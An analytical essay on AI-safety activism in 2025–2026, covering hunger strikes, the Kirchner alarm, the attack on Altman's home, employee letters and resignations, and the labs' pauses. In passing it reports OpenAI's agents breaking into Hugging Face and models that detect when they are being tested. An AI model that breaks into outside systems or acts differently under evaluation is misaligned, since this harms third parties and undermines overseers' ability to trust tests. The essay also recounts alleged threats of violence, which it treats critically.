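| Guido Reichstadter, outside Anthropic in San Francisco | 30 days from 1 September 2025 | That Anthropic stop developing frontier AI and its chief executive do all he can to stop the race |
| Michaël Trazzi, outside Google DeepMind in London | About a week in September 2025 | That Demis Hassabis promise to release no more frontier models if the other companies also stopped |
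| Elliot Callender, outside Anthropic in San Francisco | Ten days by 2 December 2026, and continuing | Any one of several concessions, including a warning on every Anthropic product |

*Activists launch hunger strikes outside Anthropic and DeepMind offices* (Thubron, 2025) reports that Reichstadter had a letter delivered to Dario Amodei's desk on the first day of his hunger strike. Trazzi fainted and ended his fast on the advice of two doctors, while Denys Sheremet, who had been fasting beside him, continued. *Hunger strikers on two continents call for an end to AI* (San Francisco Standard, 2025) describes Reichstadter coaching Sheremet on nutrition by video call.

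Morgan writes that neither company responded, although several technology and business publications covered the strikes. Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself* observed months later that Reichstadter's strike had failed to pause Anthropic's work. Trazzi came closer to getting what he wanted, as Hassabis had said by the following February that he thought he would support a pause if others joined, but there is no evidence that the strike was the reason. Trazzi's strike may have mattered more to campaigners than to DeepMind, because he went on to lead Stop the AI Race, which began by asking every company for much the same promise.

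Callender, who is 22, started posting daily updates on 23 November 2026. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) lists eight conditions, any one of which would end his strike. Anthropic could meet two of them by itself, either by stopping all AI research and training and putting at least 80% of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty, or by labelling its products with a warning headed "AI might kill everyone". He would also stop if a treaty halted AI development, or if California or the federal government took executive action against recursive self-improvement. The other four conditions required no concessions from anyone. For example, he would stop if his health fell below limits he had set.

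The warning label was a fairly shrewd request. Anthropic had already told investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose existential risks, so Callender was asking it to tell customers something similar. The label would cost almost nothing to add, though it might reduce sales considerably. He also offered to leave if the company agreed. In Baron and Diermeier's model, a threat needs such an offer, and Stop AI can't make one because it wants the companies closed. But a company that gives in to one hunger striker may expect another, and Callender had said he would take the same demand to OpenAI next.

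He expected his leverage to come from publicity. Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* quotes him as saying, "It would be bad press for Anthropic if I had to go 40+ days." *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) reports that a second protester joined him for a planned four-day fast and that several others skipped their Thanksgiving meal in solidarity. He was still there on 2 December, according to *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026), so Anthropic had evidently not agreed to the label.

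Nobody seems to have measured how the public reacts to a hunger strike over AI. The experiments on extreme protest are a poor guide because they concern tactics that disrupt or harm other people.

### The alarm over Sam Kirchner

In November 2025 OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place. Goldman reports that callers had told the police Kirchner was threatening to go to the company's offices and "murder people".

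The trouble had started inside Stop AI, where the new leader, Matthew Hall, wanted the group to talk about more than extinction because he thought people shut down when they get too scared. Kirchner apparently saw this as a retreat. According to Morgan, Kirchner stormed out of a planning meeting, returned to ask for access to the group's money and, when refused, hit Hall several times in the head. Hall says Kirchner told him that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". Kirchner later apologised, but the group expelled him, and he disappeared.

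Accounts of the danger differ. Stop AI alleged at the time that Kirchner had assaulted a member who stopped him from trying to buy weapons, according to Transformer's summary of its statement. Members later told Morgan that they knew of no specific threat and that one of them had called the police as a precaution. No attack on OpenAI followed, and Kirchner was still missing in April 2026.

Kirchner co-founded Stop AI, but the group expelled him and warned both the authorities and the AI companies, so it would be wrong to attribute the alleged threat to Stop AI. PauseAI had organised a small protest with him in 2024. After the alarm, PauseAI US announced that it had not worked with Stop AI since that group's founding.

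### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The petrol bomb attack on Altman's home took place on 10 April 2026. Police arrested a 20-year-old man, who allegedly also went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break its glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. What is known of his contact with campaigners comes mainly from the groups themselves:

- **PauseAI** said he had joined its public chat server two years earlier. It said that none of his 34 messages explicitly called for violence. In one, from December 2025, he wrote that it was "time to actually act".
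- **Stop AI** said he had joined its public forum several months before the attack, introduced himself and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Someone told him firmly that it would, and he stopped using the forum.

Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. They have an interest in playing down any connection, but other users of those forums could have contradicted them. On this evidence, he took part in the movement's public discussions, but neither group planned, encouraged or helped with the attack.

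Critics also argue that the movement's warnings can radicalise people, whether or not they belong to its groups. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter AI Panic, told Fortune that talk of imminent extinction can have this effect on young and anxious people even if nobody calls for violence. Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to Stop AI, had made a similar point after Kirchner disappeared, begging people to stop saying that AGI might kill everyone by 2027.

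This is a difficulty for anyone who follows Soares's advice to speak bluntly, but it doesn't settle whether the warning is true. The extremism researcher Mauro Lubrano thinks it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups, and he thinks ignoring people's concerns can push some of them towards violence. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, argued that non-violent organising gives people "something other than violence to do". The suspect had found two groups that offered this, and allegedly attacked anyway. But people whom such groups have talked out of violence don't appear in the news, so one case is weak evidence of how often non-violent organising prevents attacks.

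Other attacks had no reported link to PauseAI, Stop AI or Pull the Plug. Also in April, someone fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis politician in protest at plans for data centres. In France and Germany, far-left or anarchist groups claimed responsibility for attacks on infrastructure. In September, vandals smashed windows at Mila, a Canadian AI institute founded by Bengio, who has himself warned about AI. Someone also left graffiti there about burning data centres.

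### How others treated PauseAI and the researchers

PauseAI suffered most visibly in the press. Elmore was flying to Washington to prepare a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when Altman's home was attacked. When she landed, she faced questions about the suspect and felt that people were smearing her group. Fortune's headline called both PauseAI and Stop AI "anti-AI groups", although the article carefully explained how they differ. PauseAI lost at least some of the attention it had hoped to get for its lobbying that week.

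The Kirchner affair did more damage to Stop AI, which spent the following months regrouping with advice from members of Extinction Rebellion. The group held its last public event of 2025 at City Hall instead of outside an AI company. People there prayed for everyone's safety, including that of the companies' employees. After Altman's home was attacked, Sizemore said some members were anxious about getting too closely associated with it.

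Established safety organisations had already shown they would not tolerate talk of violence. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety hired the podcaster John Sherman to run its public engagement, then parted with him after learning that he had once called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the risk. The decision protected the centre's reputation, but it lost someone it had chosen for his ability to reach the public.

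AI companies did not shut out safety researchers. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood to its premises a few months after the petrol bomb attack. Anthropic gave METR desks in October 2026, after a month-long hunger strike outside its offices and an attack on a rival's home. Its executives evidently still distinguished METR from the people responsible.

Some researchers also moved closer to the protesters. Russell testified for Kaufmyn, and David Krueger, an AI researcher in Montreal, said she could be remembered as the "Rosa Parks of AI risk". Krueger runs a campaign group, so his praise is less surprising than Russell's testimony. Neither seems to have feared that associating with a blockader would ruin his credibility.

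San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, was harsher, saying the verdict against Kaufmyn rejected the idea that protesters can "endanger public safety as a means to an end". Her concern had some basis, since a chained door can block people trying to get out, but she could have used the same words about a far more dangerous act.

The effects on funding and security are harder to trace. PauseAI was short of funds by the summer of 2026, but its budget had always been small, so the shortage doesn't show that the attack frightened donors away. Volunteers evidently kept coming, since sign-ups rose sharply that autumn. OpenAI locked down its offices during the Kirchner alarm, courts barred Reichstadter and Kaufmyn from its premises, and police formed a wall at Anthropic's door after the November arrests. Companies rarely publish their security arrangements, so outsiders would probably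 not learn of more lasting changes.

### Counterproductive, or the only thing fast enough

Fournes thinks direct action gives AI companies "a golden opportunity" to call their critics criminals and turn the public against the whole movement. Jenkins's statement was close to what he predicted, although it came from a prosecutor, not a company. The French experiment on climate protest also supports his view. But critics who obey the law may be treated harshly too. For example, OpenAI's subpoena to Encode was delivered during dinner.

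Activists who favour disruption reply that there is no time for slower methods. "We are in an emergency," Reichstadter wrote when he began his hunger strike. PauseAI's plan to win over legislators is slow, and AI might be designing its own successors before the plan works. *alistair's shortform* argues that disruption creates publicity and outrage, which force people to think about an issue they had been ignoring and can lead to a government moratorium. It also describes direct action on AI as extremely neglected.

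Urgency is a good reason to prefer faster methods, but it does not make blockades fast. Stop AI says on its website that non-violent movements can reach their goals quickly "when a large enough group of people cooperate", but about 20 people came to the press conference where Kaufmyn announced her sentence. She was jailed almost 18 months after her protest at OpenAI's door. Forcing people to notice AI also achieves less when most of them already want it regulated. Kaufmyn said in 2026 that the group was turning towards City Hall, since legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies", a view PauseAI's lobbyists would share.

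PauseAI is also less separate from these groups than its statements suggest. It marched through London with Pull the Plug in February 2026, months before Fournes condemned direct action. In March, some of its members joined the Stop the AI Race march in San Francisco, where Stop AI and Reichstadter also took part. The march was lawful, and a large coalition can't easily check everyone's record. But a reporter who wanted to treat them all as one movement could have cited real events as evidence.

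### Two explanations of the same autumn

Someone who believes in a positive radical flank effect could say that the protesters outside Anthropic helped METR get desks inside, because they made testers seem more acceptable by comparison. A sceptic could say that METR would have got its desks sooner, or on better terms, if nobody had thrown a petrol bomb. The known facts fit both explanations, as well as a third, in which the protests hardly mattered and Anthropic was reacting to the break-in at Hugging Face and to its own chief executive's promise.

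The effect may also have differed between groups. METR could have gained from looking reasonable while PauseAI lost time and goodwill answering questions about a stranger on its chat server. We can't infer the effect of sit-ins from an attack by one man whom no group sent. Stop AI's sit-ins were so small that most people probably never heard of them. Even if they had no effect, a blockade on the scale of the M25 protests might have a large one.

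PauseAI US could provide some better evidence. It had meetings with members of Congress planned for the week after the attack on Altman's home. If it published how many offices cancelled, and how many cancel in an ordinary week, outsiders could directly measure how much the attack reduced a lawful group's access to politicians.

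## Employees who go public, and the 2026 calls for a slower pace

Politicians and reporters who would ignore an unknown protester will often listen to someone who has just quit OpenAI or Anthropic. Employees who speak out have the inside knowledge of a moderate and get the publicity of a radical, but they can lose their jobs and a good deal of money.

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Managers notice when people leave but may not learn why. They can learn the reason from complaints, and they are more likely to listen if they think the critic might leave. But the people who care most about a problem tend to leave first, so the organisation loses its best critics.

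Employees who stay risk having their objections discounted. Hirschman discussed officials who doubted the Vietnam War but stayed in President Johnson's administration, where colleagues came to treat them as the resident critics and stopped taking them seriously. He also saw that leaving doesn't always get a person away from the problem. Unlike a shopper who switches soap brands, a researcher who expects her employer to cause a catastrophe will suffer from it even if she quits, so she has a reason to keep fighting the company from outside.

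### Kokotajlo and the right to warn

Daniel Kokotajlo has spoken out publicly since he left OpenAI in April 2024, having lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement, risking equity that he said made up about 85% of his family's wealth, but he kept the equity when OpenAI backed down. This is one of the clearest cases of a departing employee changing a company's conduct, though OpenAI changed only its contracts and not how it trained its models.

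That June, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent body. They also asked companies not to punish anyone who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. They explained that whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal conduct, and much of what worried them was legal. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous, evidently because they thought signing by name was risky.

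California's SB 53 now protects some safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to their managers, but not those who post the same warning on social media.

### A letter that the bosses signed

On 28 July 2026 a much larger group published *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatories from the leading AI companies at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the software developer Simon Willison later put the number at 1,324. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "pace" automated AI development. They wrote that each company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

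They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The signatories included Dario Amodei, several of Anthropic's other co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Sam Altman told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An employee therefore risked much less by signing this letter than the one in 2024. The letter is also weak evidence that staff were putting pressure on their managers, since they were addressing Washington together.

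It did show that people at rival companies agreed about the danger. Tyler Johnston, whose Midas Project had received one of OpenAI's subpoenas the year before, told Nolan that such a strong consensus in a bitterly competitive industry was a warning to take seriously.

### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September with a post that had drawn more than 115 million views by the next day. He wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He also called on other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

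Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and would have received his first shares after six. He said he therefore had nothing to gain by talking up the company's value, which is a good answer to people who suspect that warnings of extinction are advertising. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, which could suggest a motive for embarrassing Anthropic, but he had criticised both companies.

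He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but feared that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners. He also thought that excessive suspicion of OpenAI and China sometimes helped people at Anthropic justify pressing on.

### What inside experience adds and what it costs

Coxon could tell the public what his colleagues believed, and that models detecting when someone is testing them had become "just a daily fact" of the work. Outsiders would struggle to learn either of these things themselves. But a few months at Anthropic do not make someone much better at predicting whether AI will kill everyone. Many readers of his post probably did not separate what he had seen from what he predicted.

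It helped that people who kept their jobs said similar things. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He has more to lose by saying so than Coxon did, and he knows more about current models.

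A former employee's knowledge soon goes out of date. By November, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were alarmed by unreleased models that Coxon had presumably never used. Some argued that the companies should stop developing them immediately, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models*, which cites an Axios report with more than two dozen sources. People who talk to reporters anonymously can keep their jobs and their access, but readers can't check who they are or what they have at stake.

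Working closely with outsiders can get an employee fired, even without a public protest. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and that it put nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni gave a similar account.

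Wang's case involved an executive's email, which she could see because she had helped with recruiting. Korbak, Wang and Balesni say in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that she had asked OpenAI to remove this access, opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. They also say the firings left former colleagues afraid to speak.

OpenAI said that all three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that it had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what they described. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that the company denied firing them for raising concerns. OpenAI would not say what the larger breach was, so outsiders can't judge who is right. The firings could hurt moderates either way, because an evaluator learns a lot from employees who answer questions freely.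 A company could give METR a desk while its staff became too nervous to talk.

Companies also have a reason to listen to their staff. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that executives fear being seen as the bad guys because it would make talented people harder to hire and keep. Amodei describes a similar effect in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Recruits who do this tell managers why they went elsewhere, which managers don't learn from exit alone. Amodei has an obvious interest in believing that companies respond this way, since it helps justify Anthropic's existence, but he is also well placed to know.

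### From the break-in to the flotation

During 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both began to say that AI development should slow down. Staff, campaigners and accidents may each have helped cause this, so the order of events matters.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 June | Anthropic calls for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development |
| 11 to 13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
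| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents were responsible |
| 28 July | Employees publish *Pacing the Frontier*, with Amodei among the signatories |
| By 30 July | Altman endorses the letter and says the break-in forced OpenAI to pause training |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it paused some training of its latest models for two weeks |
| 31 August | Anthropic says it paused some higher-risk training for several weeks |
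| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman agrees with him |
| By 25 September | OpenAI announces a broader pause for its most capable models |
| 29 September | Six technology companies sign a voluntary accord at the White House |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares begin trading, and former employees join a rally outside |
| 30 November | Amodei announces a delay to the training of Anthropic's next model |

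In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", according to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express.

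### What caused the change

If accidents caused the calls for a slowdown, those calls should have started after July, and OpenAI should have acted first because its own agents did the damage. OpenAI's pauses fit this explanation well. Altman said the break-in was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and Amodei gave it as one of his two reasons for writing. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had called for a way to pause five weeks before the break-in. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also reports that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay he announced in November.

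If staff pressure was the cause, we would expect leaders to have followed their employees and used their language. The language is the best evidence of that pressure. According to the letter from the fired researchers, Wang coined the term "pacing" and the employees' petition popularised it. Amodei then used the term in the title of his essay and linked to the petition. Coxon resigned only four days before the essay was published, so the resignation may have influenced its timing.

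But Amodei had signed the petition in July, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had co-written the company's June paper, so Anthropic's leaders were not simply following their staff. Employees might have started organising the petition before the break-in, since it appeared a week after OpenAI's disclosure. That is far from certain, because OpenAI's staff had organised just as quickly during the 2023 board crisis.

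Outside campaigning does not explain the timing very well. Campaigners had been asking for a pause since 2023, when Amodei thought the idea "made little sense" because the models of the time were too weak to learn much from. He still says that "pacing does not mean halting", language that PauseAI does not use. But a company might also say this to offer something milder than protesters were demanding. The employees' argument that no company can slow down alone also resembles the reasoning behind Trazzi's conditional promise.

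Google is a rough comparison. Protesters also marched to its offices, and its employees signed the petition. Yet it released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a scornful account of Amodei's second essay. Marches and a staff letter were apparently not enough to make a company hold back its models, though Google may have made less visible changes. Agents from both of the companies that did pause training had broken into other organisations' systems.

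A company acting on commercial and regulatory interests would time its warnings to its advantage and prefer rules it could accept. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when it made its June call. Alberto mentions the view that Amodei's September essay was a marketing ploy in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. By July, Anthropic and OpenAI also had reason to want predictable rules, because the Trump administration had suspended two of Anthropic's models for several weeks and delayed the full release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

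The strongest evidence for self-interest is a draft federal bill that Anthropic was quietly promoting in October. According to Wiblin, the draft would have let only the Commerce Secretary ask a court to stop a model's training, and only by showing an imminent risk. Any order would have expired after 45 days. The draft would also have overridden most of the main state AI laws, including California's.

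After critics attacked the draft, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part about state laws. In November, Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. This looks like a concession to public pressure. The effect of that pressure is easier to trace here than in anything that happened in September, because critics objected to a specific text before Anthropic changed its position. Anthropic has so far changed what it says about legislation, but may not lobby for what Amodei described.

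Amodei wanted a slowdown mainly because AI had begun to speed up its own development. This reason fits Anthropic's June call, and METR's measurements later gave it some support. Anthropic's leaders may well have been frightened by their own data, and staff and campaigners may have mostly affected how and when they said so. Internal messages could settle much of this, and the lawsuits filed in November may make some of them public.

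The different steps most plausibly had different causes. Accidents explain OpenAI's pauses fairly well, and what Anthropic saw in its own research may explain its early call. Self-interest helps explain why both companies preferred promises they could keep without losing control of their business.

### How much slower

The summer's pauses were short. OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*, and released GPT-6 Astra six days later. The broader pause in September had no fixed end, and it is unclear whether OpenAI had resumed by December. OpenAI and Anthropic both kept releasing frontier models in the autumn, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* ("Fear of losing control"). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November.

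The White House accord is weaker than a pause. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce the agreement in court. Two weeks earlier, Trump had rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown. An accord without legal force let him show concern about safety without restraining the industry, and the companies could sign it without giving up much.

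Coxon and Kokotajlo spoke at the rally outside Anthropic on 19 November. Coxon wanted the company to lobby for a complete ban on recursive self-improvement and said, "At this point, the companies are the problem", according to IBTimes UK. Africanews' *US: Protesters demand human control over AI* reports that the crowd chanted "build it at a human pace", so protesters had by then taken up the employees' word. David Krueger doubted that the protest would influence Anthropic's staff, some of whom he thought had become too accepting of the company's approach. Investors were not put off either, and the shares closed at $97.17, above the $83 at which Anthropic had sold them.

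Eleven days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model. The work would start at least six weeks late, in January at the earliest. The rally probably did not cause the delay, because pretraining had been due to begin in November. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay goes beyond a statement of concern, since Anthropic did not make it conditional on its rivals doing the same. But Anthropic's shares rose about 5% that day, so investors do not seem to have expected the delay to cost the company much.

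Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to research more capable models. Amodei wants a law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, said that even the longer wait would allow progress to accelerate dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Two researchers at the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, feared that companies would continue dangerous work with "a stamp of approval".

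Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agreed with much of Amodei's essay but did not expect Anthropic to lobby for the essay's proposals. To test this, he suggested that someone write the strong federal bill Amodei describes and ask Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports the bill. Democrats take control of Congress in January, around when Anthropic plans to resume training.
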